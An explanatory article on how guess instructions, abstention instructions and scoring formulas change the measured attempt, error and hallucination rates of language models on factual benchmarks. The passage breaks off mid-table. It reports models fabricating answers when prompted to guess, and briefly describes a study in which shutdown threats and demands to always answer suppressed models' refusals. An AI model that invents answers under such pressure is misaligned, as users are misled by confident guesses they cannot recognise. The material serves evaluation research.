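# How prompts, abstention instructions and graders change the measured attempt and error rates of language models

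## What an attempt rate is and how it is measured

A factual question benchmark is a fixed list of questions with known answers that researchers use to test a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The questions are short and ask for facts such as a birth date or the name of a court case. The model usually has no web search, so it has to answer from what it retained from training. It can answer each question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain, which means replying with something like "I don't know". The attempt rate is the share of all questions the model answers, whether correctly or not, and the error rate is the share of all questions it answers wrongly.

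Both rates depend partly on the model and partly on the evaluation setup, which is everything in the test except the model and the questions. The setup includes the instruction sent with each question, the written grading rules, the second model that applies those rules, and the formula applied at the end. Changing any of these can change the rates even if the model stays the same.

Most of the public numbers discussed here come from three benchmarks. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. The set is hard by construction because the question writers kept only questions that OpenAI's own models answered incorrectly in at least one of four responses.

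*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google, 2025) cuts SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked when a Colombian municipality was founded) and questions whose sources conflicted. It keeps SimpleQA's three labels and headline metric but rewrites parts of the grading rules.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics from law to software engineering. Its main score subtracts points for wrong answers. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not directly comparable with those of the first version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

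### One question, start to finish

One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

The tester sends the question to the model, with or without an instruction. AA-Omniscience, for example, puts the same instruction before each question, telling the model to give just the answer and to be clear when it does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The model then replies in free text.

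Next, a grading model takes the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns a label. Under SimpleQA's rules, "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because half of it contradicts the reference. "I don't know the answer to that question" is not attempted. Many real replies hedge or give only a partial answer, and their label depends on the grading rules.

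AA-Omniscience has a fourth label, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail. One of its questions asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partially correct, while "28.0" is incorrect.

After grading, the rates are calculated from the labels alone. If a reference answer is wrong, a correct reply can be labelled incorrect, and the totals won't show the mistake. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions, and from the disagreements they estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty.

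### From labels to rates

Here, *c* is the share of questions the model answers correctly, *i* the share it answers incorrectly, *p* the share it answers partially correctly and *a* the share on which it abstains. These shares add up to 1. SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified have no partial label, so *p* is zero for both.

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Attempt rate | c + i + p (the same as 1 − a) |
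| Accuracy | c |
| Error rate | i |
| Correct given attempted | c / (c + i) |
| F-score (SimpleQA) | 2c / (2c + 2i + a) |
| Net score (AA-Omniscience) | 100 × (c − i) |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | i / (p + i + a) |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and correct given attempted, an average that falls closer to the lower of the two. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%, about the same as a model that is right in 80% of its attempts but has an accuracy of only 19%.

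The net score is based on another of their suggestions, which was to subtract a penalty for each wrong answer and count abstentions as zero. Jackson and colleagues set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer. They called this score the Omniscience Index, and the firm now calls it the Net Score.

The hallucination rate is the easiest of these to misread because its denominator excludes correct answers. A rate of 50% means that, of the questions the model did not get fully right, it answered half incorrectly and either abstained or gave a nearly correct answer on the rest. If the model gets almost everything right, the rate can be based on only a handful of questions.

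### The same replies under different formulas

On Artificial Analysis' current *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, the top model depends on the metric. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting leads on accuracy, with 79%, and on net score, with 67. Net score is accuracy minus the error rate, so Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly (derived). It failed to get 21% fully right, and its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, is roughly 57% (derived; rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its "Medium" setting has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, 4%.

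So when it doesn't get a question right, the model that comes first on two of the three charts gives a wrong answer more than half the time, while Carbon almost never does. This is partly because Carbon abstains or gives a partial answer much more often. Settings of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores (67, 65 and 64), so Carbon's net score is at most 64. Given its 4% rate, Carbon's accuracy is therefore at most about 66%, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on at least about 32% of the questions (both derived). Fable 5.2 attempted at least 91% (derived).

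Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person asking, but a composite score uses fixed weights that someone has to choose. In its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With those weights, this benchmark would add more to Carbon's index score than to Fable 5.2's if Carbon's accuracy were above about 53% (derived), even though Carbon trails on both accuracy and net score.

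A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the same chart, at 8%, and judging by its name it has only 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. That net score would have put it fourth among 36 models at the launch of AA-Omniscience, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. The lowest attempt rate they saw in a real model was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

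The metrics can also give conflicting results for a single upgrade. In September, before version 1.1 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, but the overall score did not change. Wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, which cancelled the gain in correct answers and left both models with a net score of 43.4 (derived). The hallucination rate rose by nine points while the error rate rose by less than two, partly because the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and Fable 5.1 had fewer of these. Even if Fable 5.1 had made no more errors than Fable 5, its higher accuracy would have raised the hallucination rate to about 67% (derived).

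SimpleQA Verified allows a fuller comparison because Haas and colleagues list each model's attempt rate. The models date from 2025 and are no longer the leading ones, but the pattern is clear. The last three columns are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Attempt rate | Accuracy | Correct given attempted | F-score | Error rate | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
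| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 55.6% | 43.6% | 11.7 | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 53.8% | 52.3% | 43.7% | 7.2 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 28.3% | 16.3% | 2.9 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 27.8% | 28.7% | 28.2% | 69.1% | −41.3 | 96% |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are adjacent in the official ranking, with F-scores a tenth of a point apart, but Opus 4 was wrong on 16% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 69%. Opus 4 is also level with GPT-5 on correct given attempted, although GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly.

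### The answering threshold

Opus 4 attempted about a third of the questions and Flash nearly all of them. The gap could reflect a difference in knowledge, or only a difference in how sure each model has to be before it answers. The usual approach is to suppose that a model has some probability of being right on each question, and that it answers when this probability is above a certain point, called the answering threshold, and abstains below it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces this idea to a reject rule that Chow published in 1970.

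In this invented example, a model is asked 100 questions in ten groups of ten. Its chance of being right is 5% on each question in the first group, 15% in the second, and so on up to 95% in the last. If it answers every question, the expected result is 50 right and 50 wrong. The other rows show the expected results when the same model, with the same knowledge, answers fewer questions.

| What the model answers | Right | Wrong | Abstained | F-score | Net score | Hallucination rate |
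|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Questions above a 50% chance | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 20% |
| Questions above an 80% chance | 18 | 2 | 80 | 30% | 16 | 2% |
| A random half | 25 | 25 | 50 | 33% | 0 | 33% |

The first three rows differ only in the threshold, yet the hallucination rate ranges from 100% to 2% with no improvement in the model itself. The best threshold also depends on the metric. Accuracy is highest when the model answers everything, and the hallucination rate is lowest when it answers nothing. The net score peaks at a threshold of one half because it subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one.

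Turning one abstention into an attempt adds one to the denominator of the F-score formula, and adds two to the numerator if the answer is right. A guess therefore raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score (derived). Claude Opus 4 had an F-score of 28% on SimpleQA Verified, so a guess with a 15% chance of being right would have raised its expected score. Wei and colleagues make the weaker point that guessing always raises the expected F-score when the chance of being right is above 50%.

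A model under test has no access to the scoring formula unless the prompt states it. Within a run, the prompt's wording can shift the model's threshold for answering, and the formula then determines whether that shift appears as an improvement.

In the last row of the example, the model attempts 50 questions, as in the second row, but it chooses them at random and gets twice as many wrong. It lacks discrimination, the ability to tell the questions it can answer from those it cannot. Better discrimination reduces errors at the same attempt rate, whereas a higher threshold reduces them only by also losing some right answers.

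Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that deals with yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, has separate measures for sensitivity and the decision threshold, called the criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines both using the hit rate H (how often the model acts when it should) and the false-alarm rate FA (how often it acts when it should not). Sensitivity is z(H) − z(FA), and the criterion is −½ [z(H) + z(FA)], where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve.

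*AgentAbstain* (2026) applied these measures to AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than answer factual questions, and counted a hit when an agent declined a task it should have declined. From one generation of DeepSeek's models to the next, sensitivity barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The older model declined about 56% of the tasks it should have declined and 13% of those it should have carried out, while the newer one declined about 46% and 8% (derived). The newer model therefore did worse on the first rate and better on the second, mainly because it was more willing to act.

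Real models do not have a sharp threshold of this sort. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) let models abstain on multiple-choice questions and fitted the probability of abstaining to the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. The fit gives an implicit threshold and a "policy temperature", which describes how gradually the model shifts from abstaining to answering. Moon found small open models that declined some questions under a low stated threshold and then answered the same questions under a higher one, which no fixed set of probabilities can produce. The threshold is still a useful idealisation, provided it is not mistaken for an actual component of the model.

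To measure discrimination on factual questions, a tester needs the four shares and also the answers the model would have given where it abstained. Moon got those answers by rerunning the questions with an instruction never to abstain, then asked each model, in a fresh chat, whether its own answer was correct. This allowed Moon to compare abstention with self-assessment at equal attempt rates. If a model had abstained on 200 questions, for example, Moon instead dropped the 200 answers with the lowest self-assessed chance of being correct, and counted the correct answers each method discarded. The models' own abstentions discarded about 7 more correct answers per 100 than the self-assessment did, though the 95% interval runs from 1 to 12 and Moon calls such comparisons fragile, because they shifted with the grader and with answers that changed between prompts. Leaderboards publish results from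 one run under one instruction, so when a new model's error rate falls and its abstentions rise, readers can't tell from those results whether the model has a higher threshold for answering, better discrimination, or both.

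## Bare questions and instructions to guess

Some testers send each question on its own, with no advice about guessing or abstaining. A doubtful answer is worth giving in an exam, but "I don't know" may be more useful to someone who will act on the reply. A bare question, such as one about who scored against Argentina, doesn't indicate which situation applies, so the model has to infer it.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares model evaluations to a multiple-choice test, where a wild guess might be right but a blank is certain to score zero. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that abstaining is never the best choice if it counts as wrong, because it scores 0 while some possible answer always has a chance above zero of being right.

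Outside exams, a wrong answer can do harm. OpenAI's guidelines for its models, as Kalai and colleagues summarise them, rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. They don't quantify the differences, so the ranking alone doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers.

Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy benchmarks have left language models "always in exam mode", but that description fits some models much better than others. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that o1-mini and o1-preview, early models that reason at length before replying, abstained more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and suggested that the extra reasoning might help a model recognise what it doesn't know. If so, the effect is not dependable, because o4-mini, a later reasoning model, abstained on less than 3% of SimpleQA's questions when given only the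 questions.

Models with similar knowledge can also differ in how often they try to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models on entities drawn from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the entity's description in 38.8% of their responses. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of all its responses and Gemma in 58.7%, so Llama abstained about 31% of the time and Gemma less than 3% (derived). The questions and prompts differ from SimpleQA's, so these rates don't apply to SimpleQA, but the contrast between the two models is hard to attribute to knowledge.

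The same model can also guess on some questions and decline others. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each invented a different expansion. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, declined most of the bare questions in the test described next.

### Epoch AI's guess instruction

The research group Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified itself, using the questions and grading prompt that Google published. Until August 2026, it sent models only the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%.

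These differences directly affected the scores. Epoch AI reports plain accuracy instead of the F-score, so an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer. On the bare questions, Haiku 4.5 could therefore score at most 18% and Sonnet 4.5 at most 36%, regardless of their knowledge, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could score up to 98% (derived). Epoch AI runs the benchmark partly to supply scores for an index that combines many tests into one measure of capability, where readers would naturally attribute a low score to a lack of knowledge.

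On 27 August 2026, on the recommendation of Generality Labs, Epoch AI began adding an instruction to guess after each question. The instruction begins with "This is a guessing game, not a test". Epoch AI then tells the model that there is no penalty for being wrong and that an uncertain guess is far more useful than "I don't know", and finally asks for a single best guess.

To choose this wording, Epoch AI tried nine candidate instructions, plus the bare question, on all 1,000 questions with 12 models, or 120,000 replies if each combination ran once (derived). Across the models it then re-evaluated, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI retired the scores it had measured without the instruction, so its older SimpleQA Verified results are not a baseline for its newer ones.

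The change was uneven across models, which the average does not show. If the re-evaluated models were the same 12, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 would account for about 12 of the original 15 percentage points (derived), and the other ten would have declined about 3% of the questions on average. The new instruction may therefore have changed little for most models, though it changed most of the replies from a few.

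Epoch AI's note gives neither the eight rejected wordings nor their results, so it is unclear whether the chosen wording worked mainly because it promised no penalty or because it mentioned a game, and whether a plain "give your best guess" would have worked as well. The note also omits how many of the new guesses were right. Without that number, it is hard to tell how much a model that declines 82% of questions knows about the ones it declines.

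### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

Kalai and colleagues report that number for two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. They put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to both models, first bare and then with a statement of the scoring. The no-penalty version of that statement is "only fully correct answers receive credit (so make your best guess if unsure)". Unlike Epoch AI's wording, it states plainly that the answers are being marked, but it has the same purpose. GPT-4.1 labelled the replies in both conditions.

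The last three columns of this table are derived from the published shares.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained | Hallucination rate | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% | 23.4% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% | 20.9% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, guess instruction | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98% | 22.0% | −54.9 |
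| o4-mini, guess instruction | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 99% | 20.3% | −59.1 |

On bare questions, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini. With one added sentence telling the models to guess, GPT-5-mini leads by 1.6 points, so the order reverses (derived). Both gaps are statistically significant (*p* < 0.01).

The gap in errors also almost disappears. GPT-5-mini's error rate was 56 points lower than o4-mini's on bare questions, but less than 3 points lower with the guess instruction (derived). GPT-5-mini makes things up about as readily as o4-mini when the prompt asks for guesses, so its lower hallucination rate on bare questions (25%, against 97% for o4-mini) does not show a deep resistance to making things up.

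GPT-5-mini's original abstentions had some value because they prevented many wrong answers. The guess instruction turned 61.7 percentage points of abstentions into attempts but raised accuracy by only 5.8 points, so the model answered only about 9% of the newly attempted questions correctly (derived). It gave about 2,670 more answers, of which about 250 were right and 2,420 were wrong.

GPT-5-mini was right on 43% (derived) of the questions that it had chosen to answer when they were asked bare. If it had been abstaining at random, its accuracy would have been about the same on the questions it answered and the ones it declined, near its 22% accuracy over all attempts with the instruction to guess. It was evidently much better than chance at identifying the questions it would get wrong. In the terms of the previous section, it has real discrimination, but the instruction to guess lowered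 its answering threshold so far that the discrimination no longer affected the results.

The 9% is a net figure that assumes GPT-5-mini did equally well in both conditions on the questions it answered in both, but language models' answers often vary between runs. For every point of accuracy it lost on those questions, its success rate on the new ones would be about 1.6 points higher (derived). Only a large loss would put that rate far above 9%, and o4-mini, which answered nearly everything in both conditions, lost just 0.4 points overall.

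The 9% average also doesn't show where the model's threshold for answering was, because it may have had a nearly even chance on some of the questions it skipped and no chance on others. The model seems to have answered too freely for some purposes, since it got more of its bare-question attempts wrong than right. Under a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, it would have done better to abstain on everything.

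GPT-5-mini's F-score fell from 23.4% to 22.0% with the guess instruction, even though its accuracy rose. New guesses raise the F-score only if they are right more often than half its current value, here about 12%, and these were right 9% of the time on average. GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini on both the F-score and the net score with either prompt. The reversal results from both the prompt and a metric that gives no credit for abstaining.

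### Four larger models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran the same comparison on four models that were then among the strongest available and now have newer successors. The researchers also tested versions with penalties for wrong answers, which belong with the discussion of stated penalties. The accuracy figures below are theirs. The other two columns are derived from their reported score for the same bare-question replies, which deducts one point for each error.

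| Model | Accuracy, bare question | Accuracy, guess instruction | Error rate, bare question | Abstained, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 46% | 30% | 33% |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 had many abstentions that could become guesses, and only its accuracy changed much. The published scores are rounded to two decimals, so the abstention rates could be off by about 1.5 percentage points, which hardly matters for a rate of 33%.

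Opus 4.5 ranks last with or without the guess instruction, but it trails Grok 4 by 12 points on bare questions and by only 3 with the instruction (derived). So about three quarters of the apparent knowledge gap between these two models was a difference in willingness to guess. With the instruction, Opus 4.5 still trails Gemini 3 Pro by 25 points.

If Opus 4.5 answered every question once it was told to guess, about 27% of its new answers were right, compared with 55% of the answers it had given without the instruction (both derived). It could therefore have correctly answered roughly one in four of the questions it had abstained on, against one in eleven for GPT-5-mini. Opus 4.5 may still be as good at judging what it knows, because it knows more of the answers overall, so even a well-chosen set of abstentions will include more questions it could have got right.

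These runs show little sign that an instruction to guess makes models try less hard and so lowers the accuracy of those that were already answering. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 scored the same to the nearest point with both prompts. Epoch AI's "guessing game" wording more strongly invites a casual answer, but there is no equivalent comparison for it.

The paper calls the second model GPT-5, but *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the accompanying code, lists GPT-5.2 with the same total cost to the cent. One of the names is presumably a mistake, so that row may describe GPT-5.2. Kalai and colleagues used each model's default settings and did not equalise cost, and they say that the experiment is not a controlled comparison between models. Comparing one model's results under the two prompts is more reliable than comparing different models.

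Their main purpose was to test a technique for reducing hallucinations. A model answers the question twice, judges whether the answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not. On bare questions, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's error rate from 28% to 9% (derived) but lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%. The other three models lost between 3 and 13 points of accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the technique.

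With the no-penalty instruction, the technique instead raised every model's accuracy by one or two points. Because abstaining was pointless under that instruction, Kalai and colleagues modified the technique to have the model choose the better of its two answers. The result supports asking twice and shows that the same two answers can serve different goals, but it doesn't show that a model can abstain more without losing accuracy.

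### Instructions to always answer in deployed products

Instructions similar to guess instructions also appear outside benchmarks. Some companies that build products on language models demand an answer in the system prompt, a standing text sent to the model along with each user's messages. *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) gives the examples of document-search tools told to "always provide an answer" and customer service bots told "do not refuse the customer".

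If such a prompt affected GPT-5-mini as the guess instruction did, users would receive about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions as hard as SimpleQA's (derived). Unlike a tester who asks for guesses, a customer who never sees the system prompt does not know that the replies are guesses.

Kumar tested 11 models with a demand of this kind. Most of the study concerns threats to shut a model down or replace it, and its 67,221 scored responses cover all the conditions. The control without threats, with 19,206 responses, is the part relevant to ordinary products. In it, each model did the same 291 tasks three times with no added text, and three times with a harmless system message and a closing instruction. For tasks that included unanswerable questions, the closing instruction was to pick a letter from A to D and not to "claim insufficient information".

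Accuracy fell by 27 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17 for Grok 4.20 and 16 for GPT-5.4. It fell by 3 points or less for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could be due to chance. Kumar counts eight of the 11 models as significantly worse, but one of them, Gemma 3 27B, would miss the stricter cut-off that the study applies to its main results. The significance tests also treat three attempts at the same task as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Neither problem is big enough to explain the larger drops.

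The correct response to an unanswerable question is to refuse, so a model that obeys an instruction to answer gets the question wrong by definition. The drops may therefore show only that the models did as they were told, much as GPT-5-mini did when given permission to guess. This is a simpler explanation than Kumar's, which is that the models' ability to recognise what they don't know collapsed. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results fit the simpler explanation. Under a threat combined with the demand to answer, its score on unanswerable questions fell from 100% to 15.7%, while its score on answerable ones barely changed.

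Only 133 of the 291 tasks test whether a model can refuse unanswerable questions. Another 125 ask it to find errors in a proposed solution, but the closing instruction in those tasks includes a claim that the solution is correct, which is closer to misleading the model than to demanding an answer. The remaining 33 test whether it asks for clarification. Kumar does not break down the no-threat results by type of task, so Gemini's 27 points are not a measure of lost abstentions.

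The study is also only indirectly relevant to system prompts. Kumar placed the demand at the end of each task, where Epoch AI also put its guess instruction, and a model might give the same words more or less weight in a system prompt. The control differed from the baseline in two ways, because it added a harmless system message as well as the demand. The message probably doesn't explain the result, since even a threatening system message made almost no difference without the demand in another part of the study. The experiment is decent evidence that a short demand to answer can suppress refusals in many models, but it gives no figure that a company could apply to its own product.

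Kumar's results show that Gemini 3.1 Pro can abstain, even though it declined only 2% of Epoch AI's bare SimpleQA questions. Without the closing instruction, it refused nearly all of Kumar's unanswerable questions. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, and a model may treat an answer it can't recall quite differently from a question nobody could answer from the information given.

The same distinction may explain an apparent conflict between the Claude results. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose nine points when it was allowed to guess, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 hardly reacted to Kumar's demand. A guess at a SimpleQA question could be right, so permission to guess gives the model a reason to try, whereas any letter it picks for an unanswerable question is a fabrication. However, the two results come from different models and different wordings, and nobody has yet run both instructions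 on both kinds of question.

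## Permission to say "I don't know"

An abstention instruction pushes a model in the opposite direction from a guess instruction. It can be a sentence that allows or urges the model to say it doesn't know, or an extra option, such as "Unknown", on a multiple-choice question.

Any of these instructions can lower the error rate, but so would deleting half the answers at random. The share of withheld answers that would have been right is more useful, because withholding answers raises the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) only if that share is below half. To measure it, a tester has to ask the same model the same questions with and without the instruction.

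### A sentence that allows abstention

AA-Omniscience gives models a fairly mild instruction to be clear when they don't know. Jackson and colleagues describe it as telling models to answer only if they are confident, but the prompt never mentions confidence. A model can therefore give a plausible but doubtful answer without disobeying the instruction.

All but one of the models at launch still attempted at least 65% of the questions. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of them incorrectly (derived). Permission to abstain didn't stop GPT-5 from guessing, though it may have reduced the guessing. The paper has no run without the instruction, so its figures don't show how much difference the instruction made.

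The only model below 65%, at 42%, was almost certainly Claude Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy of 16% and hallucination rate of 26% mean that it answered about 38% of the questions either fully correctly or wrongly (derived). To reach 65%, it would have had to give partially correct answers to more than a quarter of the questions.

The same model declined 82% of SimpleQA Verified when Epoch AI sent it the questions with no added instructions. It therefore attempted about 42% of one set with permission to abstain, and 18% of another set without it. Permission is unlikely to have raised the attempt rate. The questions differ, and the model's settings may have differed too, so comparing the two benchmarks can't replace the missing run of the same questions with and without permission.

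### Sentences that urge it

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without an abstention instruction. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and focuses on questions that have no proper answer, for instance because the problem is unsolved, the premise is false or necessary information is missing. Its main score is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Without the instruction, average recall ranged from 43% for s1.1, a reasoning model, to 71% for Qwen2.5 32B, the model s1.1 was trained from.

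The added system prompt told models to respond "I don't know" rather than guess when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification if a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. Recall rose for both standard and reasoning models, though Kirichenko and colleagues plot the gains without listing the values. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, did not fall significantly.

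Stable precision offers limited reassurance, because it can barely change while needless abstentions more than double. Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and a prompt raises correct abstentions from 60 to 80 and needless ones from 3 to 8. Precision, the share of abstentions that are correct, falls only from 95% to 91%.

Besides encouraging abstention, the prompt also gave the model a knowledge cutoff date, which helps with questions about recent events. The grading counted many answers with a disclaimer as abstentions, so a model could raise its recall by adding caveats to its answers. The prompt was about questions that nobody could answer from the information available, and a model may treat these differently from questions about facts it can't remember.

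Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, used 50 questions and three older OpenAI models to test an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient. Ten questions came with enough text to answer them. On the other 40, the right response was to abstain, because the text was missing, contradictory or irrelevant, or because the prompt required a confident answer without evidence to support one. Answering any of those 40 counted as a hallucination.

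With no instruction, GPT-4o hallucinated on 30% of the 50 questions and GPT-4o-mini on 38%. The instruction cut both rates to zero, but it also led each model to abstain needlessly on one of the ten answerable questions. With so few answerable questions, the true rate of needless abstention could be anywhere from almost zero to about 45% (derived, 95% interval).

Another test in the same study shows how scoring can hide that drawback. Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, with no supporting text. All three models answered every question without the instruction. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62.

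The scoring counted every abstention as correct because the prompt contained no evidence. But models can answer many such questions from training, which is what SimpleQA tests. GPT-4o received a perfect score for abstaining, though it presumably could have answered many of the questions correctly. An instruction that mentions "evidence" may lead a model to disregard what it learned in training, so a tester who wants to measure factual recall should probably avoid the word.

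### Mild and extreme wording

More forceful wording doesn't always make models abstain more often. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav et al., 2024) compared three versions of a prompt on 2,900 multiple-choice questions. Each question had five options, including "I Don't Know/None of the above", and in half of them the researchers replaced the right option with a wrong one to make abstaining correct. The standard prompt only listed the abstention option. A milder clause warned of the consequences of wrong answers, and an extreme clause put the model under heavier pressure, based on research into how models respond to emotional language.

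Their 900 questions on Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India, show the trade-off. GPT-4 Turbo abstained on 33% of the unanswerable questions with the standard version, 51% with the milder clause and 62% with the extreme one. On the answerable questions, its share of right answers fell from 48% to 43% and then 38%, while its needless abstentions rose from about 8% to 17% and then roughly 31% (derived). So around half of the additional answers it withheld would have been right. Random guesses among the four options other than abstaining would have been right only a quarter of the time, so some of the withheld answers were more than guesses.

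For two of the six models, the extreme clause led to fewer abstentions than the milder one. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, abstained on 27% of the unanswerable questions with the standard version, 65% with the milder clause and 54% with the extreme one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose only slightly, from 1% with the standard version to 10% with the milder clause and 7% with the extreme one.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026), a follow-up, tested newer models on questions that combine text with images. It dropped the milder clause and compared only the standard and extreme versions. It used two question sets, one with 553 science and technology questions and the other with 1,526 questions about long documents. The researchers made roughly half of each set unanswerable, for instance by masking part of an image, hiding a page or adding a contradictory caption.

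The table gives the results for models that replied without writing out their reasoning first. In each cell, the first number is for the standard version and the second for the extreme clause. The last column is derived.

| Model and question set | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, science | 1% → 42% | 61% → 60% | 0% → 5% |
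| GPT-5, science | 5% → 37% | 68% → 62% | 1% → 11% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, science | 4% → 18% | 50% → 47% | 1% → 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 17% → 71% | 67% → 65% | 2% → 9% |
| GPT-5, documents | 2% → 54% | 63% → 61% | 1% → 7% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, documents | 4% → 38% | 58% → 60% | 1% → 7% |

Most of the new abstentions were on unanswerable questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that these models have signals of uncertainty that they don't normally act on, and the rise from 1% to 42% rules out a simple inability to abstain. The clause worked best where the flaw was easy to see. In a run where Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reasoned step by step, it abstained on 86% of document questions whose evidence had been removed, but only 38% of those with contradictory evidence.

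The researchers put the loss of right answers at 1% to 5%, which slightly understates it. GPT-5 lost 6.5 points on the science questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 7.3 when it reasoned step by step. GPT-5's extra needless abstentions also seem to have been poorly chosen. About two thirds of them replaced right answers (derived), which is no better than abstaining at random, since GPT-5 got 68% of the questions right. That estimate is rough because there were only 300 answerable science questions. On the document questions, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, losing about one right answer for every three or four needless abstentions (derived).

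The same wording also affected some models much more than others. On the document questions, the extreme clause raised correct abstentions by 54 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34 for Qwen. Even when every model gets an identical instruction, part of any difference in their results comes from how strongly the instruction affects each model.

### An "Unknown" option

A tester can also invite abstention by adding an answer option, without any instruction about abstaining. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models 1,000 logic questions, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Half of the conclusions were true and half were false. The researchers then asked the same questions with "Unknown" as a third option.

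Half of the questions come from FLD, a set of artificial puzzles that take up to 20 steps to solve. The other half come from FOLIO, whose puzzles are shorter and written in ordinary English. The error rates are derived.

| Model and question set | Accuracy, two options | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" | Error rate, two options | Error rate with "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
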